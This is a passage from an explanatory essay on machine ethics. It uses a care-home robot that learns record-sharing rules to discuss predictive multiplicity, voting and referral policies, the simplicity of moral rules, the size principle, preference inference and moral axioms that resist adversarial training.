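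Marx and colleagues compute both measures on the training data, where the robot would score zero. They prove that discrepancy is at most

```
2 × (error rate of the baseline) + ε
```

where ε is the extra error allowed to a rival. With only two possible verdicts, two models can disagree on a case only if one of them is wrong about it. If the baseline and all its rivals fit every judged case, they can't disagree there. A home that measured multiplicity on its judged cases would conclude that it had none. It should use a log of new requests instead, and nobody has to judge them first, because we can compare the rules' verdicts without knowing which is right.

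The published values of ambiguity and discrepancy come from predictions about people's behaviour, and some are high. For COMPAS, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17% among linear classifiers at most one percentage point less accurate than the best. A quick check with 1,100 ordinary regression models greatly underestimated these figures, at 10% and 7%. Across the study's eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In one dataset it was 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants, so the choice of model affected predictions for a much larger share of the African-American defendants.

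With rule lists and the same one-point tolerance, Mata and colleagues found an ambiguity of 29% and a discrepancy of 11%. Two of their lists, 62.5% and 60.9% accurate, disagree about 32.5% of the defendants. One depends on juvenile offences, the current charge and the number of earlier offences, and the other depends largely on sex and age. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports an ambiguity of about 52% across more than two million trees for employment data. A wider tolerance admits more models, which can raise ambiguity but never lower it, so an ambiguity figure means little unless the tolerance is also reported.

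These figures are not estimates of how often rival ethical rules would disagree. The best linear classifier for COMPAS misclassified about a third of the defendants, so equally accurate models could differ on many of them. The robot's rules, by contrast, fit every verdict and disagree on new cases because there are so few verdicts.

### Acting only if every rival permits

One cautious policy is to share a record only if every rival rule permits it. For the robot, this means following "either", one of the boundaries of its version space. If the intended rule is among the rivals, the robot will never share a record that the intended rule forbids, no matter how many rivals there are or how improbable the intended rule seemed. The policy also deals with the planning problem, since "no_consent" forbids telling the niece through a nurse.

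The drawback is that the robot refuses all four kinds of unjudged request. If the home meant "either", all four refusals are correct. If it meant "no_consent", two are wrong, and the robot turns away a daughter who has her mother's signed form. If it meant "both", all four are wrong.

The unanimous policy becomes less useful as more rivals are added. An unbiased learner always has a rival rule that forbids everything the supervisor has not already permitted, so under this policy it could do only what she has already permitted. The policy is useful only if something other than her verdicts, such as a limit on rule length, has excluded the more absurd rivals, and any mistake in excluding them carries over to the policy.

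### Taking a weighted vote

A vote lets the robot act even when a few of the rival rules forbid the action. With equal votes, the four rules tie on every new request. A designer who trusts short rules could halve a rule's weight for each extra literal, in the spirit of MDL. "No_consent" and "outsider" then get 4 votes each, "both" gets 2 and "either" gets 1. When the physician asks for a record without consent, "outsider" and "both" permit it with 6 votes, against 5 for "no_consent" and "either". The vote is also 6 to 5 for sharing when an outsider has consent. The vote therefore gives the same answer as "both" on all four kinds of request, although "both" has only 2 of the 11 votes.

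If the program learns what is permitted instead, the result is reversed. "Either" becomes the three-literal rule that permits sharing with staff who have consent, and "both" now needs two rules and four literals. The two policies swap weights, and the vote is 6 to 5 for refusing all four requests. The verdicts and the four policies are unchanged, so the robot's behaviour depends on which label the designer called positive.

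Copies of the same rule, written differently, can also distort a vote. In *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning*, Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick (2025) point out that many different trees divide the cases identically, and that complicated divisions have more such trees. To avoid giving those divisions extra votes, they group trees that make the same predictions and keep one from each group. Among the six sets of rules that BBenum would find for the robot, "no_consent" and "outsider" have one copy each, so the copies happen to cancel out.

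A close vote should not settle the matter if one mistake is much worse than the other. Let p be the share of the votes for permitting. The robot can compare expected harms and share the record only if

```
p × (harm of a wrongful refusal) > (1 − p) × (harm of a wrongful disclosure)
```

With 6 votes to 5, the agent would refuse if a wrongful disclosure is more than 1.2 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Someone has to make a moral judgement about how bad each error is, because the four verdicts do not include one. The formula also treats p as a probability, though p may reflect only the length of the rules.

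### Referring split cases to a person

The robot could instead ask the supervisor whenever its rules disagree. Her answer settles the request and eliminates some of the rules. If she forbids the physician's request, only "no_consent" and "either" remain. If she then permits a daughter with consent to see a record, only "no_consent" is left. Two answers are enough because none of the four rules depends on sensitivity. If the robot considered all sixteen consistent rules, the same two answers would leave four of them.

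Choosing questions in this way is a form of active learning. Nguyen and colleagues let a committee of near-best trees vote on unlabelled cases, then request the correct label for the case with the most evenly split vote. They report accuracy gains of up to 20% on five standard datasets. In their experiments, every case already had a correct label, but a supervisor may find a case morally hard and may answer differently next week.

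Referral also takes up her time. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes that if a system abstains from every case with conflicting predictions, its abstention rate equals its ambiguity. With the ambiguity found for COMPAS, a person would have to decide 44% of the cases. The designer could reduce the load by referring only close votes, but the system might then ignore a lone rule that happens to be right.

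Before installing the robot, its designer could generate one situation from each part of the region where the rules disagree and ask the supervisor about it. The designer could also read the rival rules. With four rules this would take a minute, and she might notice that "both" lets staff read anything. She can't read millions of trees, though, and adding a criterion may still leave too many. When Marx and colleagues used a measure of fairness to choose among their near-best COMPAS models, 102 models were still within one percentage point of the best on that measure.

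Marx and colleagues argue that when a prediction about someone depends on the choice of model, that person should have a say in the choice and be able to contest the result. They also suggest giving such people the benefit of the doubt. That is harder in the care home, where a decision that favours the daughter may go against her mother.

### When refusing is the wrong act

All these policies fall back on refusal as the safe option, which it often isn't, as with the paramedic who asked for an unconscious resident's list of medicines. The policies compare as follows, assuming that the robot's rivals are the same four rules and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad:

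| Policy | Physician, no consent | Daughter, with consent | Paramedic, no consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| follow "no_consent" alone | refuse | share | refuse |
| share only if all rivals permit | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| vote weighted by length | share | share | refuse |
| refer split cases | ask | ask | refuse |

In the last column, the robot never asks anyone, because the paramedic's request is outside the four rules' region of disagreement.

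A wider set of rivals can help if the robot's vocabulary includes emergencies. Suppose `not emergency` is an allowed condition and the designer keeps all five consistent hypotheses of up to three literals: "no_consent", "outsider", "both", and the first two with an exception for emergencies. Three forbid sharing the list and two permit it, so a robot that follows the unanimous policy would still refuse, but one that refers split cases would now ask. With the weights used earlier, the rules that permit sharing have 2/7 of the total weight. Sharing then has the lower expected harm if a wrongful refusal is more than 2.5 times as bad as a wrongful disclosure, which it surely is when the resident may die.

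It would not help if the home also taught the robot when withholding information is forbidden, because one rival rule might then forbid sharing the list and another might forbid withholding it, leaving the robot with nothing it may do. Referral has a similar weakness, because the robot is in effect refusing until the supervisor answers. The robot also needs a separate instruction, written beforehand, for emergencies in which nobody answers.

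The robot can check a single request without listing every rival rule. To compute ambiguity, Marx and colleagues find, for each case, the most accurate classifier that contradicts the baseline on it, then check whether that classifier is within the tolerance. The robot could do something similar by running an ILP program twice, once with the new request added as forbidden and once with it added as permitted. For the physician's request, the shortest hypothesis has two literals either way, so the comparison doesn't favor either answer. For the paramedic's, it has two literals if the request is forbidden and three if it is permitted. If the designer has the robot ask about any request where the two lengths differ by at most one literal, it will ask about both. Two runs take much less computation than a full listing, though each can still be slow if the rule space is large.

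The test is misleading if the vocabulary has no predicate for emergencies. The paramedic's request then looks the same as one the supervisor forbade, so the run that treats it as permitted finds no consistent hypothesis of any length. A designer could easily mistake this for the strongest possible support for refusing, but the run failed only because no rule could mention the emergency.

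## Whether intended obligations are simple

Comparing the lengths of two hypotheses is a sensible way to judge a request only if length is related to what the supervisor meant. The statistical arguments for short rules do not establish this, because they work equally well for any small set of rules. But the rules people teach one another might be short because people have to state them, remember them and apply them in a hurry.

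### Rules that people can teach

Rule consequentialists have the best-developed argument for simple moral rules. On their theory, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the rules that would do the most good if generally accepted. People have to learn rules before they can accept them, and the burden of learning counts against the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) compares two hypothetical codes. Once accepted, the simple Code A has a value of n, and the more complicated and demanding Code B has a value of n + 5. Getting a new generation to accept Code A subtracts 1 from its value, and getting them to accept Code B subtracts 7. Code A is therefore better, with a net value of n − 1 against n − 2.

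Brad Hooker, a leading defender of the theory, also wants moral rules to be public, so that people know what to expect of one another. If your neighbours will lie whenever they calculate that lying does more good, you cannot trust them much. Patients will likewise confide in a nurse more readily if they know the home's rule about records. They can only know the rule if somebody can explain it to them.

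This reasoning leads to a familiar code. It forbids harming the innocent, stealing, lying and breaking promises, and it requires people to look after their family and friends and to do good to others generally. Hooker adds an overriding rule about preventing disasters. The code is short, but the rule about disasters is an exception to several of the others, and a learner that minimises length tends to leave out exceptions.

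The argument from teaching also favours simplicity only up to a point. Code B would be the better code if the burden of teaching it were less than 6. Copying a long rule into a robot takes almost no effort, so a designer who can write the rule down has little reason to prefer Code A. Teaching by cases takes more work, because each condition in a shortest rule needs its own contrary case. This is a reason to expect the robot to end up with a short rule, but it doesn't show that the home has one. Rule consequentialists ask which rules people should adopt, whereas the supervisor may mean to teach the home's actual rule, which may be untidy because it grew out of thirty years of complaints and lawsuits.

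### Simple theories and complicated verdicts

Philosophers often count simplicity as a virtue of a moral theory. Paulson writes that much of the motivation for consequentialism is the wish for a unified explanation of our considered moral judgments. Act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own results, has a single principle, and we can write it with two literals:

```
wrong(X) :- better_alternative(X).
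```

The robot can observe consent, recipients and the kind of record, but not whether an act had a better alternative. The same theory might need hundreds of rules when stated in terms the robot can observe, so a simple theory does not guarantee a short rule. Simplicity may help philosophers choose between theories that agree on every verdict, but a program that learns only from verdicts does not have to choose between them.

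W. D. Ross, whose duties the Andersons built into their learning programs, did not think morality had a single principle. He listed a handful of basic duties, such as keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, showing gratitude, helping others and not harming them. These can conflict, and Ross gave no fixed ranking for settling the conflicts, so we have to judge each one as it comes. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim quote his view that the "moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics". Ross knew that his theory was less tidy than utilitarianism, but he thought that fitting those convictions mattered more.

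His list is usually given as seven duties, which is short enough to memorise, but the verdicts may not be as simple to describe. If each duty can favour sharing a record, favour withholding it or have no bearing on the choice, there are 3^7 = 2,187 combinations. In 1,932 of them, at least one duty favours sharing and at least one favours withholding, and the list alone does not determine which should prevail.

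One reply is that these conflicts have a lot of structure even without a ranking. If sharing is right when certain duties favour it, it should still be right when one more duty favours it too. MedEthEx relied mostly on an assumption of this kind, and Ross could accept it. But the assumption is about how duties work, not how long rules are.

Rule consequentialists reply differently, accepting most of Ross's list and offering one principle to explain it. In a chapter of Hooker, Mason and Miller's *Morality, rules, and consequences*, Phillip Montague denies that this makes their theory superior to Ross's. Even if the principle explains the list, the robot still has to learn the duties on it and what to do when they conflict.

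John Hooker and Kim object to the data, arguing that moral intuitions shift with irrelevant features of a situation, that professional ethicists' intuitions are not much better than anyone else's, and that intuition gives no guidance when ethicists disagree. The review they cite about professionals mainly concerns whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs, which is weaker evidence about the quality of their intuitions. But if verdicts are as unstable as Hooker and Kim say, some of the complexity in a set of verdicts is noise, and a learner should not try to fit all of it.

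Hooker and Kim also object to weighing duties by number. Suppose a company could please 10,000 shareholders by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. If each shareholder's benefit counts for one point, the wrong to the manager has to count for 10,001 to make the plan unacceptable, although 2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. They see no reason why the weight should depend on how many people gain. This is a good objection to adding up weighted duties, but it is less convincing against the Andersons' learned principles, which set a separate minimum for each duty and do no adding. A rule that needs a different weight for every number of shareholders is also very long, while the short rule "do not frame innocent people" gives the right answer for all of them.

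### When the same feature counts both ways

For Ross, breaking a promise always counts against an act, even if something else outweighs it. Jonathan Dancy defends particularism, the view that a feature can count in favour of one act, against another and not at all in a third case, depending on the rest of the situation. In the care home, a signed consent form normally counts in favour of sharing a resident's record. But if a son refused to visit his mother until she signed, her signature would be a reason to keep the record from him.

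Rules can express such reversals, but they get long very quickly. In the worst case, changing any one of k features always reverses the verdict. A robot that can't invent predicates then needs 2^(k−1) rules with k conditions each. Counting each rule's conclusion, that is 6 literals for two features, 40 for four and 5,632 for ten. A learner that prefers short rules would try almost all the alternatives before this one.

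Real obligations are probably not that complex, and defenders of general principles usually answer that we have described the feature too loosely. They might say that a patient's consent always counts in favour of sharing if it is freely given, and that the son never had such consent. A particularist can then describe a patient who signed freely because a doctor had wrongly told her that the law required it. The defender adds that the patient must also be well informed. Each counterexample adds a condition to the rule, and it is hard to see what guarantees that the process ends.

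People learn moral words from a limited number of cases and then mostly agree about new ones, which seems to show that their use of these words follows some pattern. But the pattern need not be short. Most people can recognise a friend's face, for example, but could not write down the rule for doing so.

The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) note in *Taking Principles Seriously* that particularists readily grant that people use rules in moral reasoning, but object to applying one rule to everything. Dancy himself allows that some features count one way by default, until something in the situation changes that. A logic program with negation as failure has the same form. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone could ever finish the list of exceptions. If Dancy is right, the home can still use "no_consent" as a default but should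 expect to keep adding exceptions for as long as the robot is in service.

### How people learn the scope of a rule

Philosophers disagree about what moral rules are like, but psychologists have studied how people learn them. Most people think "keep your promises" requires them to keep their own promises, but not to stop others from breaking theirs. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that learners can arrive at such distinctions by sound statistical inference, without special emotions or an innate moral grammar. They rely on the size principle, which psychologists had already used to explain how people learn word meanings.

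May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains the principle with dice. A friend picks one of several dice with six to ten sides and rolls it twelve times, and every roll comes up below six. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but a ten-sided die would probably have shown a higher number by now. Each result has a probability of 1/6 on the six-sided die and 1/10 on the ten-sided die, so the twelve rolls favour the six-sided die by (10/6)^12, or about 459 to 1.

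For rules, the principle is

```
P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)^n    if h covers all n examples
                = 0            otherwise
```

where |h| is the number of situations that rule h covers. To get the probability of the rule, the learner multiplies this by how plausible the rule was beforehand and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A ban on breaking your own promises covers fewer situations than a ban on letting anybody break one. If every example a child hears is about somebody breaking their own promise, each one favours the narrower ban, and the advantage grows exponentially.

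The experiments fit this account. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the work, people who saw examples of someone causing a bad outcome extended the rule to other actions and outcomes. They did not extend it to someone who failed to prevent a bad outcome unless the training included such omissions.

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, discuss the finding that one example was enough for people to infer that a rule covered only acts. This is harder to explain with the size principle, because a single example provides little evidence. They suggest that people have learned many rules, found that most of them concern acts, and expect the next one to be similar. If so, people learn each new rule using knowledge about rules in general, which the care robot cannot get from four cases.

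### Ribbons on an island

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the size principle on 480 adults. Participants saw an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then showed four ribbon wearers, all from the same group, with the statement "This is against the rule" about each. Participants judged whether other individuals were also breaking the rule. The experimenters varied the size of the violators' group, including one condition in which it was the only group on the island.

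All four violators on the island wear ribbons and are, say, Glerks. The rule could be about ribbons, about Glerks, or about Glerks with ribbons, just as the robot's rule in the records example could be "no_consent", "outsider" or "both". The combined rule needs an extra condition, so a program that minimises length would never choose it.

But under the size principle, four violators from a group that makes up 20% of the island favour the rule about that group over the rule for everybody by (1/0.2)^4 = 625 to 1. A learner with no prior preference should then apply the rule to the other group about 0.1% of the time. The table compares these predictions with what the adults did. Its last column gives the prior odds in favour of a rule for everybody that a learner would need to match the adults.

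| Violators' group, as a share of the island | Predicted | Observed | Prior odds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 28% | 243 to 1 |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 100% | 50% | 71% | 2.4 to 1 |

The last condition had no second group on the island, so participants judged an individual from a group they had not seen there.

People responded to group size as the principle predicts. They were also much more willing to apply the rule to everyone than an unbiased learner would be, and Partington and colleagues conclude that people start with a preference for inclusive rules. But no single preference fits all four conditions (last column), so this is probably not the whole explanation. Perhaps some participants guessed, or did not think of the four violators as a random sample of everyone the rule covered.

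Even so, the adults often chose a longer rule than a program that minimises length would. When the violators came from the 20% group, they confined the rule to that group in 54% of scorable trials. Young children were closer to the short rule. In the same condition, five- and six-year-olds applied the rule to the other group 66% of the time, compared with 38% for seven- and eight-year-olds.

### The size principle in the care home

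The supervisor has forbidden two requests, each from an outsider without consent. The rule "no_consent" forbids four of the eight possible situations, so the two refusals have a likelihood of (1/4)^2 = 1/16 under it. The rule "both" forbids only two situations, so the likelihood under it is (1/2)^2 = 1/4. The refusals therefore favour "both" by 4 to 1, although it is the longer rule. If we halve a rule's weight for each extra literal, as in the weighted vote, "both" still leads by 2 to 1.

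Each further refusal of an outsider without consent doubles the lead, even if the request looks exactly like c1. Such repeats did nothing to narrow down the sixteen rules that fit the table. But a learner that uses the size principle can learn something from seeing the supervisor keep refusing the same kind of request and never refuse one from a physician.

All this assumes that the supervisor picked her examples at random from the situations that her rule forbids, with each equally likely and repeats allowed. If she simply judged whatever requests came in, every consistent rule predicts her verdicts with certainty and the cases favour none of them. There is a third possibility, because the robot also has two permitted cases. Suppose she picked those at random from the situations that her rule permits:

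| Rule | Situations forbidden | Likelihood of the two refusals | Likelihood of all four cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no_consent" | 4 | 1/16 | 1/256 |
| "outsider" | 4 | 1/16 | 1/256 |
| "both" | 2 | 1/4 | 1/144 |
| "either" | 6 | 1/36 | 1/144 |

The lead of "both" over "no_consent" shrinks from 4:1 to less than 2:1, and "either", the strictest of the four rules, ties with "both". The robot could use the cases this way only if it knew how the home collected them, which the cases do not record.

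The size principle can also lead a learner to the wrong rule when the examples are one-sided. A robot that has only seen outsiders refused will infer that staff may read anything. May points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts and missed apologies, so a theory of moral learning has to explain broad rules as well as narrow ones.

*Learning social rules* objects, more basically, that learning a rule is different from understanding it. Someone who understands a rule can ask what it is for and whether a different rule would serve that purpose better. A law that lets men vote but not women fits every example of who may vote, but it is hard to think of a reasonable purpose that applies only to men. In the care home, if the purpose is to let patients decide who knows about their illnesses, "both" fails because it lets staff read everything. If the purpose is to keep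 gossip out of the village, "outsider" may be good enough. A purpose can distinguish between rules that fit the verdicts equally well, but the supervisor has to supply it.

### Working back from behaviour to preferences

The robot could try to work out the purpose by watching what people do, using methods called inverse reinforcement learning, which infer what someone wants from how they behave. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a preference for simplicity does not solve the problem of inferring what people want either.

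They describe a person by two things. The reward function R states how good each action is in each situation, by the person's own lights. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes all the person's mistakes and biases. If π is the behaviour we observe, then a planner and a reward function explain it when

```
p(R) = π
```

Many pairs do. Suppose a nurse hands records to physicians without asking the patients. She may think that this is right, or she may think it wrong and be too rushed to ask. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help. They then give three absurd explanations that always fit:

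- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π whatever the reward.
- The person wants to do exactly what she does, and takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three are almost as short as the shortest possible explanation, because any pair that explains the behaviour contains the information needed to produce π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three.

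If we reverse the reward in any explanation and have the planner reverse it back before acting, the behaviour is unchanged and the description is hardly any longer. On this measure, the explanation that a nurse wants to protect her patients and is fairly good at it is about as simple as the explanation that she wants to expose them and gets almost everything wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify how biased people are and when, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They call this a conjecture because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation. Their other results depend on a programming language in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign twice, take little code. They concede that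 someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, much as a designer can choose a vocabulary in which "no_consent" is simpler than "outsider".

Because people can read one another's preferences, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. A robot that learns from judged cases also relies on an assumption, namely that the supervisor means her verdicts and is mostly right. This assumption avoids the worst of the problem because it rules out interpreting "forbidden" as approval.

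### Principles from the form of reasons

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson do not think ethical principles can come from data about people at all. Facts about what people do or approve of do not imply what anyone ought to do. They start instead from the idea that an action, unlike a reflex, has reasons, and that a rational agent must accept the same reasons as justifying the same action for anybody. An action plan has the form "if reasons C apply to me, I will do A". It passes their generalization test only if

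```
◇a P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x))  ∧  C(a)  ∧  A(a) )
```

P means that something is physically possible, and ◇a means that agent a can rationally believe it. In words, the agent must be able to rationally believe that everybody could adopt the plan while the agent's own reasons still applied and the agent still carried it out. Their example is a shoplifter who takes a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone did this, the shop would lock up its watches and he could not get away with it, so the plan fails the test.

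The test works only if the agent states the reasons honestly. Hooker and Kim describe an ambulance driver who turns on the siren because traffic is heavy and he is late for a meeting with his boss. The plan passes when described that narrowly, because such cases are too rare for anyone to crack down on. But he would do the same if he were late to pick up his children, so his real reason is that it is important to be on time. If every driver used the siren for that reason, the city would soon stop them.

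Hooker and Kim require a plan to be as general as the agent's reasons allow. This requirement strips out conditions, as a preference for short rules does, but on different grounds. Hooker and Kim drop a condition when the agent would act the same way without it, whereas a rule learner drops one when the rule fits the judged cases without it, whatever the supervisor's reasons were.

Kim and colleagues add a utilitarian principle and a principle of respect for autonomy, which forbids an agent to adopt a plan that conflicts with another person's ethical plans without that person's informed consent. The autonomy principle could help choose between rules in the care home without a new judged case. A resident who intends to keep her diagnosis private has a plan that a physician would defeat by reading her record without permission. The principle forbids that, which counts against "outsider" and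 "both". The unconscious resident probably has no plan that the paramedic would defeat by seeing her list of medicines, so the principle does not forbid it.

Both answers need information about reasons and plans, which a log of requests does not contain. Kim and colleagues say that they do not defend deontology, the duty-based approach from which they derive the principles, and that their three principles may not be the only ones. A reader who rejects the idea that ethics follows from the consistency of reasons will find no grounds in their paper for building the principles into a robot.

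### Axioms that training cannot override

Another option is to build a few moral principles into the learner and have it learn the rest from cases. *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) does this with five axioms. Four prohibit harming people, treating them unfairly, hindering their freedom and hindering their access to resources, and the fifth is an obligation to help. When the program's general knowledge links an act to an axiom, the axiom determines the verdict. For instance, that knowledge includes the fact that kicking a dog is a way of harming an agent, so no amount of training can make the program judge kicking dogs acceptable.

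To test this, they took descriptions of wrongdoing from studies of moral development and reversed the labels, so that hitting people and eating with one's fingers both became obligatory. After training on these labels, the program answered questions about 34 moral cases and 75 matters of convention:

| | With axioms | Without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral cases judged correctly | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
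| Reversed conventions learned | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The axioms protected the program from bad moral training and barely interfered with its learning of local customs. The exception was talking back to a teacher, which the program connected with harm.

The program got the right answer in all 27 cases that fell under a prohibition, but in only one of the seven that fell under the obligation to help. A prohibition on harming people forbids every particular way of harming them, but an obligation to help does not make every particular way of helping obligatory. The program therefore could not infer from the obligation to help that one should help an injured person. Axioms of this kind would likewise not give the care robot a reason to hand the paramedic the list.

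The test also somewhat favoured the axioms. Where the original studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus chose the label that fitted their principles. They also added missing concepts to the program's knowledge by hand, and the axiom about harm forbids only what is classified as harm in that knowledge.

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, considers the objection that axioms merely give the people who write them a higher status than the people who supply the examples. He takes the objection seriously but replies that the axioms should be abstract enough not to depend on one society's outlook. However, abstract axioms leave more for others to fill in. For example, whether a physician harms a patient by reading her record without consent depends on an entry in the robot's general knowledge, and whoever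 writes that entry can forbid what "outsider" permits.
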